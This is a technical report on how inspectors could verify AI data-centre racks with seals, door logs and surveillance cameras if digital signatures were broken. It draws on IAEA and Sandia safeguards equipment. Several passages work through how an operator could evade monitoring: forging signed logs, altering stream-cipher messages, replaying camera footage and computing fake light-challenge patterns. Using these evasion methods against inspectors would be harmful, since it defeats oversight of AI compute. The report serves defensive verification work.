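An inspector in the hall can see that a door is shut, count the machines and read a meter, but these checks prove only the hall's current state. If a rack leaves for ten days and then returns, an inspector who makes four visits a year, each on a random day, has about a one in ten chance of arriving while it is gone.

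To learn what happened between visits, the inspector needs lasting evidence, such as a cut fibre. A device may also store its own readings, which the inspector can copy over a cable without using the operator's network. These readings are trustworthy only if the device's enclosure is intact. Someone who opened it may have replaced the memory, and after a signature break, the signatures on the readings can't show whether that happened. The inspector therefore has to examine the enclosure before relying on the readings, and if only an expert can recognise signs of tampering, an expert has to be on the visit.

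Some events leave neither a trace nor a record. If a device sent its readings to headquarters without keeping a copy, and the operator could forge those messages, no later visit will establish what happened.

### When an untouched enclosure can hold a false record

An intact housing shows that nobody reached the electronics through its walls. But many devices can also be changed over the connection that delivers new settings and firmware, which they normally accept if the signature is valid. Sandia's seal, for example, takes commands from headquarters. Coram and colleagues describe how the inspectorate can load the signing authority's public key into the seal beforehand, so that the seal can check who sent a command. If signatures become forgeable, a valid one no longer shows that the command came from the inspectorate. A device may then hold a false record inside an untouched enclosure,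 and opening the enclosure is not enough to detect it.

The property lost is the assurance that the approved program wrote the record with the approved settings. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA calls threats of this general kind "trust now, exploit later".

Having the device report a hash of its own firmware is only a partial answer, because a correct hash proves little if the program under suspicion calculated it. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues threats to embedded devices, considers such measurements most trustworthy when the device has a secure environment for making them.

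*Evaluating Cryptographic Vulnerabilities Created by Quantum Computing in Industrial Control Systems*, a RAND report by Vermeer, Heitzenrater and colleagues (2023), rates the difficulty of fixing key exchange as low, digital certificates as medium, and code-signing (the use of signatures to approve software) as high. It also gives code-signing the highest priority, especially the signature checks inside embedded devices. An inspectorate has a further reason to start with code-signing if one signing key approves the firmware for every seal of a given model, because a forgery under that key threatens all of them.

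The most thorough remedy is to store the firmware in memory that is physically read-only once the device leaves the inspectorate's workshop. If the settings are fixed too, an intact enclosure again protects the record, even if the signature scheme is broken. However, a programming fault then remains until somebody replaces the device or its memory. MITRE lists both unchangeable and changeable roots of trust (the components on which a device's other security checks depend) as possible sources of threats.

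A less rigid design lets readings out of the device but no data in. CISA recommends such one-way hardware links, called data diodes, for industrial networks. At an inspected site, the diode would have to be inside the sealed housing, because the operator controls the wiring outside. The office could then no longer send the device fresh random numbers, so the device's messages would need a counter or a reliable clock. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed immediately. Ordinary network isolation is weaker here than elsewhere, because a seal cut off from the internet is still connected to the operator.

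An inspector can also compare the device with a reference unit that never left the inspectorate's custody. To do this, the inspector reads the memory with the inspectorate's own equipment, without relying on the device's processor, and looks for added or altered parts. Haddal and colleagues recommend keeping offline copies of all software and a printed record of the hashes. They also recommend obtaining each hash through a different channel from the software, such as post or telephone.

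A match proves only which program is in the device on the day of the visit. Unless the firmware is read-only, someone could have installed an unapproved version in February and restored the approved one in March. The old log therefore remains doubtful unless the device has separate evidence of past updates, such as a hardware counter that advances with each update and nobody can turn back.

For devices that must accept updates, hash-based signatures are the obvious choice. In a conference presentation, Stern (2026) shows that the NSA's approved list has a separate entry for software and firmware, with two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS. Products have begun to appear, including one from the chip maker Lattice Semiconductor (the name is unrelated to lattice cryptography), described in Help Net Security's *Lattice Sentry 5.0 brings quantum-resistant firmware security to AI data centers* (2026).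 The company says the product can verify both schemes and block a return to older firmware. The product also supports elliptic-curve signatures, so a buyer would have to ensure that the device doesn't accept those for updates.

### Worked example: a badge-controlled door

At the entrance to a data hall, for example, a reader checks each person's badge and releases the lock, and a magnetic switch in the frame registers when the door opens and closes. A controller on the wall stores each event, such as "Badge 112, open 09:14:05, closed 09:14:11", and sends it to the inspectorate with a digital signature. The inspectorate supplied the controller and the switch. (Coram and colleagues report that Sandia has built an authenticated door switch, but they give no details.)

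Even with perfect cryptography, the reading can't show that only the 40 people on an agreed list entered the hall in March, which is what the inspectorate would like to claim. It shows which badge was at the reader, but a colleague may have borrowed the badge, and two people can walk through together. Three narrower claims are worth testing: the door is shut now, it opened in March only at the logged times, and only registered badges released the lock.

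The reading traces back to the badge, where step 3 reveals a problem. If the operator issues the badges, it can make a valid one for anybody, whether or not the signature scheme is broken. The badge's cryptography then protects the operator from strangers but gives the inspectorate no assurance. So suppose the inspectorate issues the badges, and each carries a certificate signed by the inspectorate.

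Now suppose the operator can forge signatures. It can send headquarters an ordinary night's log while the door stands open, and headquarters can't detect the forgery remotely. At the next visit, an inspector can compare the messages headquarters received with the log stored in the controller. A mechanical counter on the hinge, under a tamper-evident cover, would provide another check. If it shows 1,318 openings and headquarters received reports of 1,302, 16 openings went unreported, though the counter can't show when they happened.

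Step 5 determines how far to trust the stored log. If the controller sets its clock from a signed message, an opening at night could be logged as happening at the morning shift change. If it accepts signed commands, someone may have told it to ignore short openings. If it accepts signed firmware, the whole log is in doubt. The identity check and the headquarters database that lists registered badges need the same scrutiny. The results below assume that these last two are secure.

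| Claim | Controller accepts signed updates, commands and time settings | Firmware, settings and clock are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The door is shut now | In-person fallback | In-person fallback |
| It opened in March only at the logged times | No fallback, except for the number of openings | In-person fallback, if the controller's enclosure is intact |
| Only registered badges released the lock in March | No fallback | No fallback |

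Fixing the firmware doesn't make the claim about badges reliable, because a controller with sound firmware would still record a forged badge 112 as the real one. Better badges might solve this. Biometric Update reports that NIST's working drafts of June 2026 propose ML-DSA for US federal identity credentials, alongside conventional credentials for compatibility. That would help in case A only once the badge readers stop accepting the conventional credentials. CISA suggests that a physical token or a fingerprint can add protection that doesn't depend on vulnerable public keys, but warns that existing products may use such keys internally.

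The inspectorate could instead load secret keys into the badges, the reader and the controller in its own workshop, and fix the firmware, settings and clock. The claims about the door and the badges would then need only shared-key cryptography, so headquarters could keep checking them remotely after a signature break. Headquarters would still need a guard or a camera at the door to learn who was carrying badge 112.

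## Seals that are examined by hand and seals that report by themselves

A passive seal has no electronics, so a person has to examine it. An active seal monitors itself and records or reports what happens. Around 2006 the IAEA used about 30,000 passive seals a year and 2,000 active ones, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013). Breaking a digital signature scheme does not affect a passive seal identified by scratches on its metal, but the effect on an active seal depends on where the seal's keys come from.

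### The metal cap seal

The IAEA's most common passive seal is a coin-sized capsule of copper and brass. An inspector threads a wire through the hasp of a container, puts the ends inside the capsule and snaps it shut. In *Containment and Surveillance*, Richter traces the design to a US tax authority seal, which the IAEA was using by autumn 1966.

A serial number would be easy to copy, so staff identify each seal by random marks. Before sending it out, they scratch the inside of the cap, melt some solder onto it and photograph the result. Months or years later, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the marks with the photograph. They also handle the seal and look for signs of tampering. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that this judgement is "relatively subjective".

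The material for a metal cap seal costs about a dollar, but Smartt says the examinations occupy about two staff members. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 seals in 2021. If most of them were metal caps, two people working 220 eight-hour days would have had about 12 minutes for each. The IAEA waits far longer than that to learn whether a seal was tampered with, because the seal must first be removed and sent to Vienna.

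Inspectors can check other passive seals without a laboratory. The Cobra seal uses a bundle of optical fibres instead of a wire, and a blade cuts some of the strands at random when the inspector closes it. Light shone into the loop then makes a pattern that the inspector can photograph on the spot and compare with one taken at installation. Some underwater containers have bolts with randomly placed metal discs inside, and an ultrasonic reader compares their echoes. The IAEA has also adopted a successor to the metal cap, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which has a unique pattern etched into its surface. An inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and compares them with new ones at a later visit.

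All these comparisons depend on the first reference image. If an operator could replace it with an image of a counterfeit seal, the counterfeit would pass. For the metal cap, headquarters can make the reference image, keep it and do the comparison in one building. An image taken at the site has to reach headquarters and later return to a reader in the field. If a digital signature protects it on the way, even a seal with no electronics depends on public-key cryptography. Inspectors can avoid this dependence by carrying the images themselves.

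Some devices that resemble passive seals contain cryptography. Sandia Lab News (2015) describes SecuritySeal, a film with a network of resistors that sticks to the surface of a container. The device doesn't store its private key but calculates it when needed from measurements of its own physical irregularities. Lifting the film changes the resistances and therefore the key, and a reading device that has the public key can detect this change. If the signature scheme were broken, an operator who had worked out the private key could replace the film with a small computer that answers the reading device. *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)*, by Haddal, Blair and Finch, describes a ceramic seal that an inspector reads with a handheld device. This seal also contains electronics, so an inspectorate would have to ask which keys they use.

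### How a fibre loop detects an opening

An active loop seal sends light through a loop of fibre and checks that it arrives. Sandia's battery-powered Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) sends a coded signal from a light-emitting diode, as *The Development and Application of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array* (2010) explains. An operator therefore can't substitute an ordinary lamp for the diode. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), in use since 2006, sends a laser pulse about every 125 milliseconds and also checks that no light arrives while the laser is off.

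An attacker would have to cut and rejoin the fibre between two pulses to go unnoticed. The fibre is 9 micrometres across, and according to IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), there is no known way to splice it in that time. Richter adds that thicker fibres, which work with ordinary diodes, require less precision from an attacker. By that reasoning, RMSA's plastic fibre should be easier to bypass than EOSS's.

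EOSS records the date, time and duration of every opening, who has used the seal, which commands it has refused, and the state of its batteries. A foil of fine wires covers the electronics, so a drill would break a wire, and microswitches detect any opening of the housing. If either happens, the seal erases its keys, using an emergency battery that lasts about ten years. Some memory chips keep their contents without power when they are very cold, so EOSS also erases its keys at very low temperatures in case an attacker freezes the seal.

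### The algorithms in EOSS and RMSA

Richter and Sandia National Laboratories both report that EOSS authenticates its data with Triple DES, an old cipher that uses shared secret keys. The Sandia overview gives the key length as 128 bits. The IAEA says the seal also uses its secret keys to check whether a command is authorised. In its 1998 requirements for such seals, the IAEA had preferred a system with public and private keys.

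EOSS should therefore still provide remote assurance in cases A, B and C, as long as it does not rely on public-key cryptography to deliver its secret keys or approve its firmware. Both descriptions of the cipher are more than ten years old, so an inspectorate should confirm which cipher its current units use.

Triple DES is weaker than a modern cipher, though. In the usual format, 16 of the key's 128 bits are used only to catch errors, which leaves 112 secret bits. Grover's search would need about 2^56 steps to find them. At a million steps a second, the search would take about 2,300 years on one machine, or 23 years on 10,000 machines. An operator would still not finish within the seal's lifetime, but the margin is much smaller than with a 256-bit key. NIST ended its approval of Triple DES for new encryption after 2023.

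Sandia's documents conflict on whether RMSA uses public-key cryptography. Coram and colleagues present it as a seal that uses only shared keys. Hymel (2014), in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, lists a "Public Key Authentication Processor" among its parts and a 233-bit elliptic-curve signature among the requirements for active seals. Hymel is also one of Coram's co-authors, and both documents date from 2014, so the name may cover more than one version. Only the shared-key version would survive case A, so the inspectorate has to check the hardware and firmware of the units it owns rather than rely on the product name.

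### Sandia's four generations of key management

Coram and colleagues describe three changes Sandia made to the way its seals handle keys. Each change left the inspectorate with fewer secrets to deliver and protect.

A first-generation seal has two secret keys, one for authentication and one for encryption. Someone loads both into the seal by hand and enters them separately into the system at headquarters. A thousand seals therefore have 2,000 keys to protect. But these keys have no public counterparts, so the ability to forge signatures doesn't help the operator. The office can still trust the hourly "closed" message as long as the keys stay secret.

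The second generation replaces the shared authentication key with a key pair that the seal generates itself, and the third adds the signing authority. Both keep a hand-loaded encryption key, because encrypting whole messages with public-key methods would drain the battery.

If the signatures can be forged, only the encryption key still protects the readings. Coram and colleagues argue that an altered message will be malformed once decrypted, and so easy to detect. Whether they are right depends on the cipher and on what headquarters checks.

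Suppose a cipher adds a new secret number to each letter. The seal sends the word "opened", and the first secret number is 7. The letter o is the 15th in the alphabet, so the seal sends 22. The operator, who has just opened the rack, can guess what the message says and wants to change it to "closed". It doesn't know the 7, but it knows that c, the third letter, is 12 places before o, so it changes 22 to 10. Headquarters subtracts 7 and gets 3, which is c. Three more changes of this kind turn "opened" into "closed", and the altered message is still correctly formed.

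Stream ciphers work this way, with bits instead of letters. Other ciphers scramble the altered part, which headquarters can detect if it requires a strict format, the right device number and the next message number in sequence. If it accepts anything it can read, some scrambled messages may get through. The operator also has to replace the signature, which is easy if the seal attaches it outside the encryption. If the signature is inside, the operator usually has to know the old one to overwrite it cleanly. A cipher that includes a MAC would reveal any of these changes, so a second- or third-generation seal that used one could keep its remote assurance.

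Encryption doesn't stop the operator from resending an old message either. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a later Sandia seal, the Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM), that puts a counter in every message. But CoCIM uses elliptic-curve signatures, so if the signature is the only protection, an operator who can forge it can also fill in the next counter number.

In the fourth generation, nobody loads an encryption key by hand:

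1. The seal makes a temporary key pair and signs the temporary public key with its permanent private key.
2. Headquarters checks the signature, makes up half of a new encryption key, and encrypts that half with the temporary public key.
3. The seal decrypts it with the temporary private key.
4. The two sides exchange roles for the other half and then discard their temporary keys.

This protects recorded messages if someone later extracts the permanent private key from the seal. But an operator who can forge the seal's signature can send headquarters its own temporary key instead of the seal's in step 1. Headquarters then sends its half of the encryption key to the operator and accepts the operator's half in return, so the operator doesn't have to break any encryption.

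If the temporary keys use RSA or elliptic curves, a quantum computer would expose past conversations too. The operator could take a temporary public key from an old recording and calculate the private key that the seal discarded.

| Generation | What authenticates the readings | Source of the encryption key | Remote assurance after a signature break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAC with a hand-loaded key | Loaded by hand | Intact while the keys stay secret |
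| 2 | Signature with the seal's own key | Loaded by hand | Partial, if headquarters reliably detects altered messages |
| 3 | The same, with a signing authority vouching for the key | Loaded by hand | Partial, on the same condition |
| 4 | The same as in generation 3 | Public-key exchange | None |

As long as the digital signature scheme is unbroken, the later generations protect better against theft. Coram and colleagues write that in the fourth generation, only the signing authority's key pair needs close protection. But that makes the key pair a single target. Sandia planned to bring its camera, motion detector and door switch to the same standard by the end of 2016.

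The designers had good reasons for these changes, since stolen keys were an immediate threat at a time when a large quantum computer was a distant prospect. Public-key methods also became easier to run on a battery. According to Brotz, Sandia built its own fast, low-power processor for elliptic-curve signatures.

### What an inspector has to examine

For any seal, the IAEA requires an examination of the container, the means of attachment and the seal itself. Richter writes that the container still gets too little attention. On a rack, the inspector would have to look at the hinges, back panel and cable openings as well as the loop.

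| Seal | What the inspector examines on the seal | Is a laboratory needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Wire and capsule, then the marks inside the cap | Yes |
| Cobra | Loop, body and pattern of light from the cut fibres | No |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | Wire, body and etched pattern | No |
| EOSS | Loop, housing, stored log and a reply made with the secret keys | No, unless the housing looks suspicious |
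| Active seal with signatures | Loop, housing, stored log and the physical identity of the housing | No, unless the housing looks suspicious |

The last two rows differ in how well a correct reply rules out a replica. An inspector can connect a reader to an EOSS seal and ask for a reply that requires its secret keys. The seal would have erased those keys if it had detected an intrusion, so a correct reply is good evidence that the seal is the original and has not been opened. After a signature break, a correct reply from a seal with a public key is much weaker evidence, because the operator may have calculated the private key and put it into a copy.

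After a signature break, the inspector has to identify the seal's housing by its appearance. Sandia National Laboratories mentions RMSA housings with a blue swirl pattern, which an inspector could compare with a photograph, much like the scratches in a metal cap. Such a seal then works as a passive seal that also contains a log.

The inspector can read the logbook without the operator's network. *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report* (Brotz, Wade and Schwartz) describes two versions of CoCIM without a radio, built because some treaty partners would not want a transmitter in the building. If the signature scheme is broken, even a logbook read directly from a third- or fourth-generation seal is doubtful, because the seal may have accepted forged commands.

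Richter does not specify how long an on-site check takes but says it must be quick, because inspectors near nuclear material are exposed to radiation. An inspector in a data hall would have more time for each seal, though probably many more seals to check.

Sandia has also experimented with a seal that needs less judgement. It contains L-DOPA, a chemical that irreversibly turns dark brown when exposed to oxygen. One of its developers told Nuclear Engineering International that damage can start to show within an hour and is very easy to see after a day. A camera in the room could show the stain, but if digital signatures were broken, the inspectorate would need another way to authenticate the camera's picture.

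### How well seals resist tampering

Attackers don't need cryptography to defeat a seal. Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, formerly at Los Alamos National Laboratory, studied hundreds of kinds of seal over 15 years and found that an attacker could defeat every one quickly, using simple tools and supplies that almost anyone could get. Defeating a seal meant removing it and then resealing the container with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. The sample included passive and electronic seals used for nuclear safeguards, and none of them required a sophisticated attack.

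The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises, so that it can reduce them. Haddal, Blair and Finch mention that Sandia assessed EOSS in the late 1990s, but they give no results. The IAEA's claim that nobody can splice the fibre in time and the claim by Johnston's team that every seal can be beaten could both be right, because an attacker can leave the fibre alone and look for a weakness in the housing, the attachment or the container. The team's finding is also about simple attacks, and a state could afford much better ones.

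Returning to hand-checked seals after a signature break therefore makes cheating more laborious, but it does not give inspectors certainty. The operator has to defeat each seal physically and may leave a trace every time. Suppose the operator opens 50 racks and the inspectors, who examine every seal, have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attack. If the chances are independent, the inspectors have a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one. The chances may not be independent, since a method that leaves no trace on one seal may leave none on the others. An operator who can forge signatures, by contrast, can send another false message with almost no effort, and the message contains no trace of the forgery.

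An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until someone looks, which gives an attacker time to remove that evidence. An experimental seal called the Time Trap is designed to prevent this. It sits inside the container with a blank display and holds a secret number. Every minute it calculates a new hash from that number and the time. When someone opens the container, the display permanently shows the time and two letters from the hash. An intruder who wants to fake a later opening time needs the letters for that time, but can't calculate them without the secret number.

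With two letters, a guess succeeds about once in 676 attempts if all combinations are equally likely. The secret number has only 65,535 possible values, far too few to protect against a state with computers. A new version could use a longer number. The design has no public key, so breaking digital signatures would not affect it.

### Seals on racks that need repairs

The IAEA typically leaves its seals in place for several months to years. A rack of AI chips can't stay shut that long, because staff have to replace faulty parts.

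Suppose a data centre has 500 racks and opens each one four times a year, for a total of 2,000 openings, or five or six a day. Nine such sites would need more seals than the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. If the seals were metal caps, each opening would destroy one, and an inspector would have to attach a replacement. The laboratory could handle 2,000 caps a year, which would take about 400 hours at 12 minutes each, but it would be harder to have an inspector at the site every day.

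Reusable electronic seals suit this work better. The IAEA lets an operator's staff attach an EOSS seal themselves, as long as inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. Under the same rule, a technician could seal a rack after a repair, but an inspector would have to verify the seal before the rack could be opened for the next one. An inspectorate might accept a remote check instead, but the repair schedule would then depend on authenticating the seal. If someone broke the signature scheme used by a fourth-generation seal, the inspectorate would have to either send someone for every repair or let the operator open racks unchecked.

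An "open" message from a seal on a store of spent nuclear fuel may be an alarm, but in a data hall, frequent repairs would trigger such messages several times a day. The operator could announce the rack, time and part for each repair in advance, so that the inspectorate can look for openings that match no announcement. Even then, a seal that reports a 20-minute opening can't show whether the technician replaced a fan or removed a chip.

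Nuclear inspectorates have partly solved a similar problem. According to Richter, plant staff seal casks of spent fuel themselves, using electronic seals linked to cameras that film the work. A similar link on racks could start a recording whenever the loop opens. But the recording would add little after a signature break if the camera also relied on signatures.

A seal around a smaller space would need to be opened less often. The inspectorate could seal a case around the chips and leave fans, power supplies and most cables outside, so that technicians would have to break the seal only for a fault inside the case. Inspectors could also put a reflective particle tag on each board to show whether the board had been exchanged since the last visit. The tag is a patch of acrylic with mineral flakes in a random pattern. Sandia National Laboratories describes it as extremely difficult to duplicate,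 although the device that reads it is hard to align.

Neither measure would prove that a chip removed as faulty was really broken. The operator would have to keep removed chips in sealed storage until an inspector had tested them or watched them being destroyed.

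## Surveillance cameras and the authenticity of their images

A camera over the aisle could show what a technician did while a rack was open, if the inspectorate can trust the pictures. The IAEA's current camera, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), is designed for buildings whose owner might cheat. Its protection against forgery relies on public keys at almost every stage.

### From the lens to the reviewer

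NGSS cameras take still pictures instead of video, which saves battery power and makes review easier. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier 2016) gives intervals between pictures of one second to ten minutes or more. The right interval depends on how quickly someone could remove the monitored item. The IAEA wants at least two pictures of any item that moves, so that a reviewer can tell which way it went. A long interval is enough in a store where moving the material takes a crane. A technician might pull out a server and leave the aisle in 40 seconds, so a camera there would need to take a picture at least every 20 seconds.

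The sensor sits in a sealed core together with the critical electronics and the secret keys. If someone tries to open the housing, the camera destroys the keys. Outside technicians can replace other parts without getting at the core. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes what happens to each picture:

1. The camera signs the picture with its private key.
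2. It encrypts the picture and stores it on a memory card inside the housing.
3. A unit in a tamper-indicating equipment rack fetches a copy over a protected connection and keeps it on a second card.
4. The equipment rack makes a further copy on a pair of mirrored drives and, where the inspected state allows it, forwards the picture to headquarters.

An inspector then opens the pictures in review software, which decrypts them, checks the signatures and picks out those in which something changed. Many cameras have no remote connection. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, only about a third of the agency's cameras had one shortly before the NGSS replaced the older models, so inspectors had to collect the pictures from the rest on site.

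### Which layers use public keys

Fournier counts three layers of cryptographic protection but doesn't name them. The Sandia slides describe three that fit.

| Layer | Method | Where public keys come in |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on each picture | DSA, an older US standard | The signature itself |
| Encryption of stored pictures | AES with a 128-bit key | RSA certificates, one for each picture channel |
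| Connection to the camera | TLS, the protocol that protects websites | Key exchange and certificates |

Like elliptic-curve signatures, DSA relies on a discrete logarithm, but it uses whole numbers instead of points on a curve. Shor's algorithm solves this version too, so both the picture signature and the connection fail in case A. AES survives, but the RSA certificates suggest that the camera encrypts its AES keys with the inspectorate's public key. If so, the encryption would not stop a forger, because anyone who has that public key can encrypt a false picture in the same way. Sandia's second-generation seal did not have this weakness, because its encryption key was kept secret from the operator.

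An operator who can forge certificates could also gain control of the camera. Changing the camera's settings requires both a certificate and a password, and the operator could capture the password by posing as the camera when an inspector logs in.

The IAEA had a good reason to choose public keys for its cameras. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, explains that the agency's existing system of keys and certificates makes it easier to share the cameras with other inspectorates and states. If they all shared a MAC key instead, any of them could fake pictures as well as check them.

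The IAEA has known for a decade that it would need to revisit these choices. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016) said that the technology dated from about 2007 and that the agency would need new cameras from 2025. It called for a successor that would run for at least ten years and take account of the data-security problems of the 2030s.

### Signed video from a commercial camera

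Data centres already have security cameras, and an operator may offer to share the footage. The camera maker Axis (2024) describes a design for signing continuous video. Compressed video comes in groups of frames, and each group starts with a complete picture. For each group, the camera hashes every frame, combines the hashes with details such as its serial number, and signs the result with a key unique to that camera. It also includes the hash of the next group's first frame, so nobody can cut or reorder the video unnoticed. About once an hour, the camera adds a report showing that the signing key is held in its own secure hardware.

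The video file includes the public key, so anyone with the file and suitable software can check the video. A forger could include a different public key, so the check depends on certificates that lead back to Axis, whereas in the NGSS they lead back to the inspectorate. Axis (2026) still uses RSA to sign the camera's operating system, and RSA or 256-bit elliptic curves for the certificate that identifies the camera. In case A, an operator could forge the footage and also install its own software.

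Even if its signatures are sound, this camera suits an inspectorate less well than the NGSS. The data centre owns the camera and controls its settings, and the check on the operating system does not cover those settings. Signed video is also off by default, according to Axis' *Signed video*, a guide for developers. Axis describes strong protection for the keys, but the NGSS core also encloses the sensor. If an operator could open a commercial camera and feed false data into the connection from the sensor, the camera would sign that data.

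The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) from ONVIF, an industry body for networked cameras, sets out a similar method for all manufacturers. It covers only manipulation after the video leaves the device. Anyone can remove the signatures. The software then reports the video as "not signed" and leaves the viewer to decide what that means, so an inspectorate would have to treat unsigned footage as a failed check. The format identifies the signing algorithm by a code, so a camera doesn't have to use RSA, but its secure hardware may support only a few algorithms.

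### Live viewing, later review and collection by hand

Once signatures can be forged, the operator's chances of passing off false footage depend largely on how much time it has to make it. Someone watching a live feed at headquarters no longer knows which camera it comes from or whether anyone has altered it. But the operator has to produce the false picture while that person is watching, and a recording won't show a light going off or a door opening when the viewer asks for it.

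If inspectors review the pictures remotely after a delay, the operator has hours or days to forge them and may not need any AI to do so. An aisle looks much the same from one night to the next, so the operator can send Monday's pictures again on Tuesday with new times and valid signatures. If it can't decrypt the official pictures, it can take its own from almost the same position. The review software produces no alerts for forged pictures of an aisle in which nothing moves, so an inspector may never look at them.

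An inspector who copies the memory card inside the camera knows which camera the pictures came from without needing a signature. But a signature would also have shown whether anyone had replaced the pictures earlier. Without it, the inspector has to rely on the camera's housing and on the camera not having accepted forged commands or firmware. The copies in the equipment rack are weaker evidence because they crossed the building's network, where an operator who could forge certificates could have replaced them.

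As with the door controller's log, the inspector can compare the card with what headquarters received. A list of hashes lets the inspector do this in minutes.

### A genuine picture of a false scene

Digital signatures do not protect against tampering with the scene in front of the camera. If someone places a photograph of the aisle before the lens, the camera produces a validly signed image of that photograph, with the correct time and serial number. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that cryptographic authentication cannot detect this. Post-quantum signatures would have the same limitation.

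One remedy is to place cameras so that each can see another. The operator would then have to cover one lens without the other camera recording it, or show both a false scene at once. This arrangement works only as long as the cameras' digital signatures remain secure. In 2011 the IAEA was also developing a laser range finder to counter tampering in front of the lens. Such a device could detect that the nearest surface had moved from five metres away to half a metre.

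An operator can also turn off the lights. The IAEA treats surveillance without enough light as inconclusive and has a battery-powered lamp as a backup. A data hall that runs without staff for much of the day may normally be dark, so the inspectorate would have to agree on lighting in advance or bring its own.

### Testing a scene with light

To protect a camera from radiation, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) placed it behind a shield and used mirrors to carry the image to it. This created several metres of optical path where someone could insert a false picture. To detect such a substitution, the inspectorate shines spots of light into the scene in a pattern that the operator can't predict, and software compares successive pictures to see whether the spots appear. The inspectorate can vary the spots' colour, brightness, number, size and position. This method would also work with an ordinary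 camera. A clock on the wall would be simpler but less secure, because its owner can set it to any time.

Baldwin and colleagues built a bench version from an NGSS camera, with a path of about two metres and four light-emitting diodes, one blue, one red and two at or beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. They chose diodes over lasers, which would reach further but could injure eyes. The blue spot was visible on a toolbox even in a brightly lit room. They had not yet developed software to extract the pattern automatically or linked the lamps to the camera's timing. They write that their approaches would easily expose a substituted image, but they report no trial in which anyone tried to substitute one.

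The claim needs some qualification, because the lamp would also cast a spot on a photograph placed in front of the lens. The software would have to check where the spot appears in the picture, which depends on how far away the lit surface is. If the lamp is 10 centimetres to one side of the lens and points straight ahead, its spot appears about 1 degree from the centre of the picture on a rack five metres away, and about 11 degrees from the centre on a photograph half a metre away.

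Baldwin and colleagues also suggest putting reflectors and polarisers in the scene if the operator permits it, though they don't work out a design. A reflector that returns light towards its source would flash when the inspectorate's lamp came on. A polariser passes only light vibrating in one direction, so if the inspectorate turned the polarisation of its lamp, a patch behind the polariser would brighten and darken, while a printed copy of the patch would hardly change. An LCD screen in front of the lens might also be detectable, because its light is polarised.

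These tests are good at exposing a fixed photograph or an old recording. If the inspectorate can switch four lamps on and off separately, each picture has 16 possible patterns, and the operator's chance of guessing ten in a row is about one in a trillion. But an operator that can see the pattern doesn't have to guess. Because light is additive, it can measure each lamp's effect in advance and add the effects together. For example, a point on a rack door might have a brightness of 90 under the room lights. If the blue lamp adds 14 and the red lamp adds 6, the brightness with both on will be 110, as long as the sensor responds linearly. Five pictures, one with each lamp on alone and one with all four off, are enough to calculate all 16 patterns.

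AI video generation helps an operator fake the harder parts, such as people walking through a lit spot or unexpected requests from viewers. In August 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive scene at 24 frames a second. The view from a fixed camera over an aisle is easier to fake than a freely moving one, since most of the picture stays the same and the operator can photograph the real place as often as it likes. Reflectors and polarisers add effects to measure, but the operator has daily access to them. It would be unwise to assume that any of these patterns is too complicated to fake.

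### Sensor noise as a fingerprint

The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity. One may always read 1 per cent too bright and its neighbour 2 per cent too dark. These differences are hard to see in a single picture, but an analyst can recover them by removing the scene from many of the camera's pictures and averaging what is left. The resulting pattern is unique to the sensor, so a new picture with the same pattern probably came from the same camera.

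The IAEA investigated this method mainly for analogue cameras, whose pictures travel along a cable before any device signs them. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) reports promising results from preliminary tests with commercial software on NGSS pictures, but gives no error rates. It also describes tests of a chip that detects changes in the cable.

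Sensor noise is a weak replacement for a signature. A camera's noise pattern has to be recoverable from its pictures, so anyone with enough of them can recover the pattern and add it to a generated scene. Encryption keeps the pictures from the operator at first, but it fails if the operator can break the RSA keys that protect them, and a state that shares the camera may receive the pictures anyway. The pattern also doesn't show when a picture was taken, so an old picture sent again still has the correct pattern. So does a genuine picture of a photograph placed in front of the lens. The method is most useful against a careless forger who uses footage from another camera.

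### Can a challenge replace the signature?

A challenge proves something only if the operator can't fake the reply in time and can't read or alter the challenge beforehand. Both conditions are hard to meet from another country.

If headquarters sends the lamp pattern unencrypted over the operator's network, the operator can read it before the lamps come on. Encrypting it with a key agreed by public-key methods doesn't help in case A. The inspectorate could encrypt it with a secret key that an inspector loaded by hand, but then the camera could also use a secret key to attach a MAC to every picture, which is a simpler and stronger way to authenticate the pictures. The light test would still be useful, because a MAC can't detect that someone has put a photograph in front of the lens.

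The camera could also choose the patterns itself, using a secret list that headquarters also holds. The operator then learns each pattern only when the light reaches the aisle, where the operator's hidden camera can record it. If headquarters reviews the images later, the operator still has time to forge them. For example, the operator sees a blue spot at 14:00:07, adds one to its false picture for that time, and sends the picture that evening.

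During live viewing, the operator has less time to alter the picture, but probably still enough. Light in an optical fibre takes about 80 milliseconds to travel 8,000 kilometres and back, and ordinary internet delays can vary by tens of milliseconds. A computer can add a lamp's measured effect to a picture in a few milliseconds, so headquarters would have trouble telling the extra delay from normal variation. If the camera takes one picture a second, the operator has even more time.

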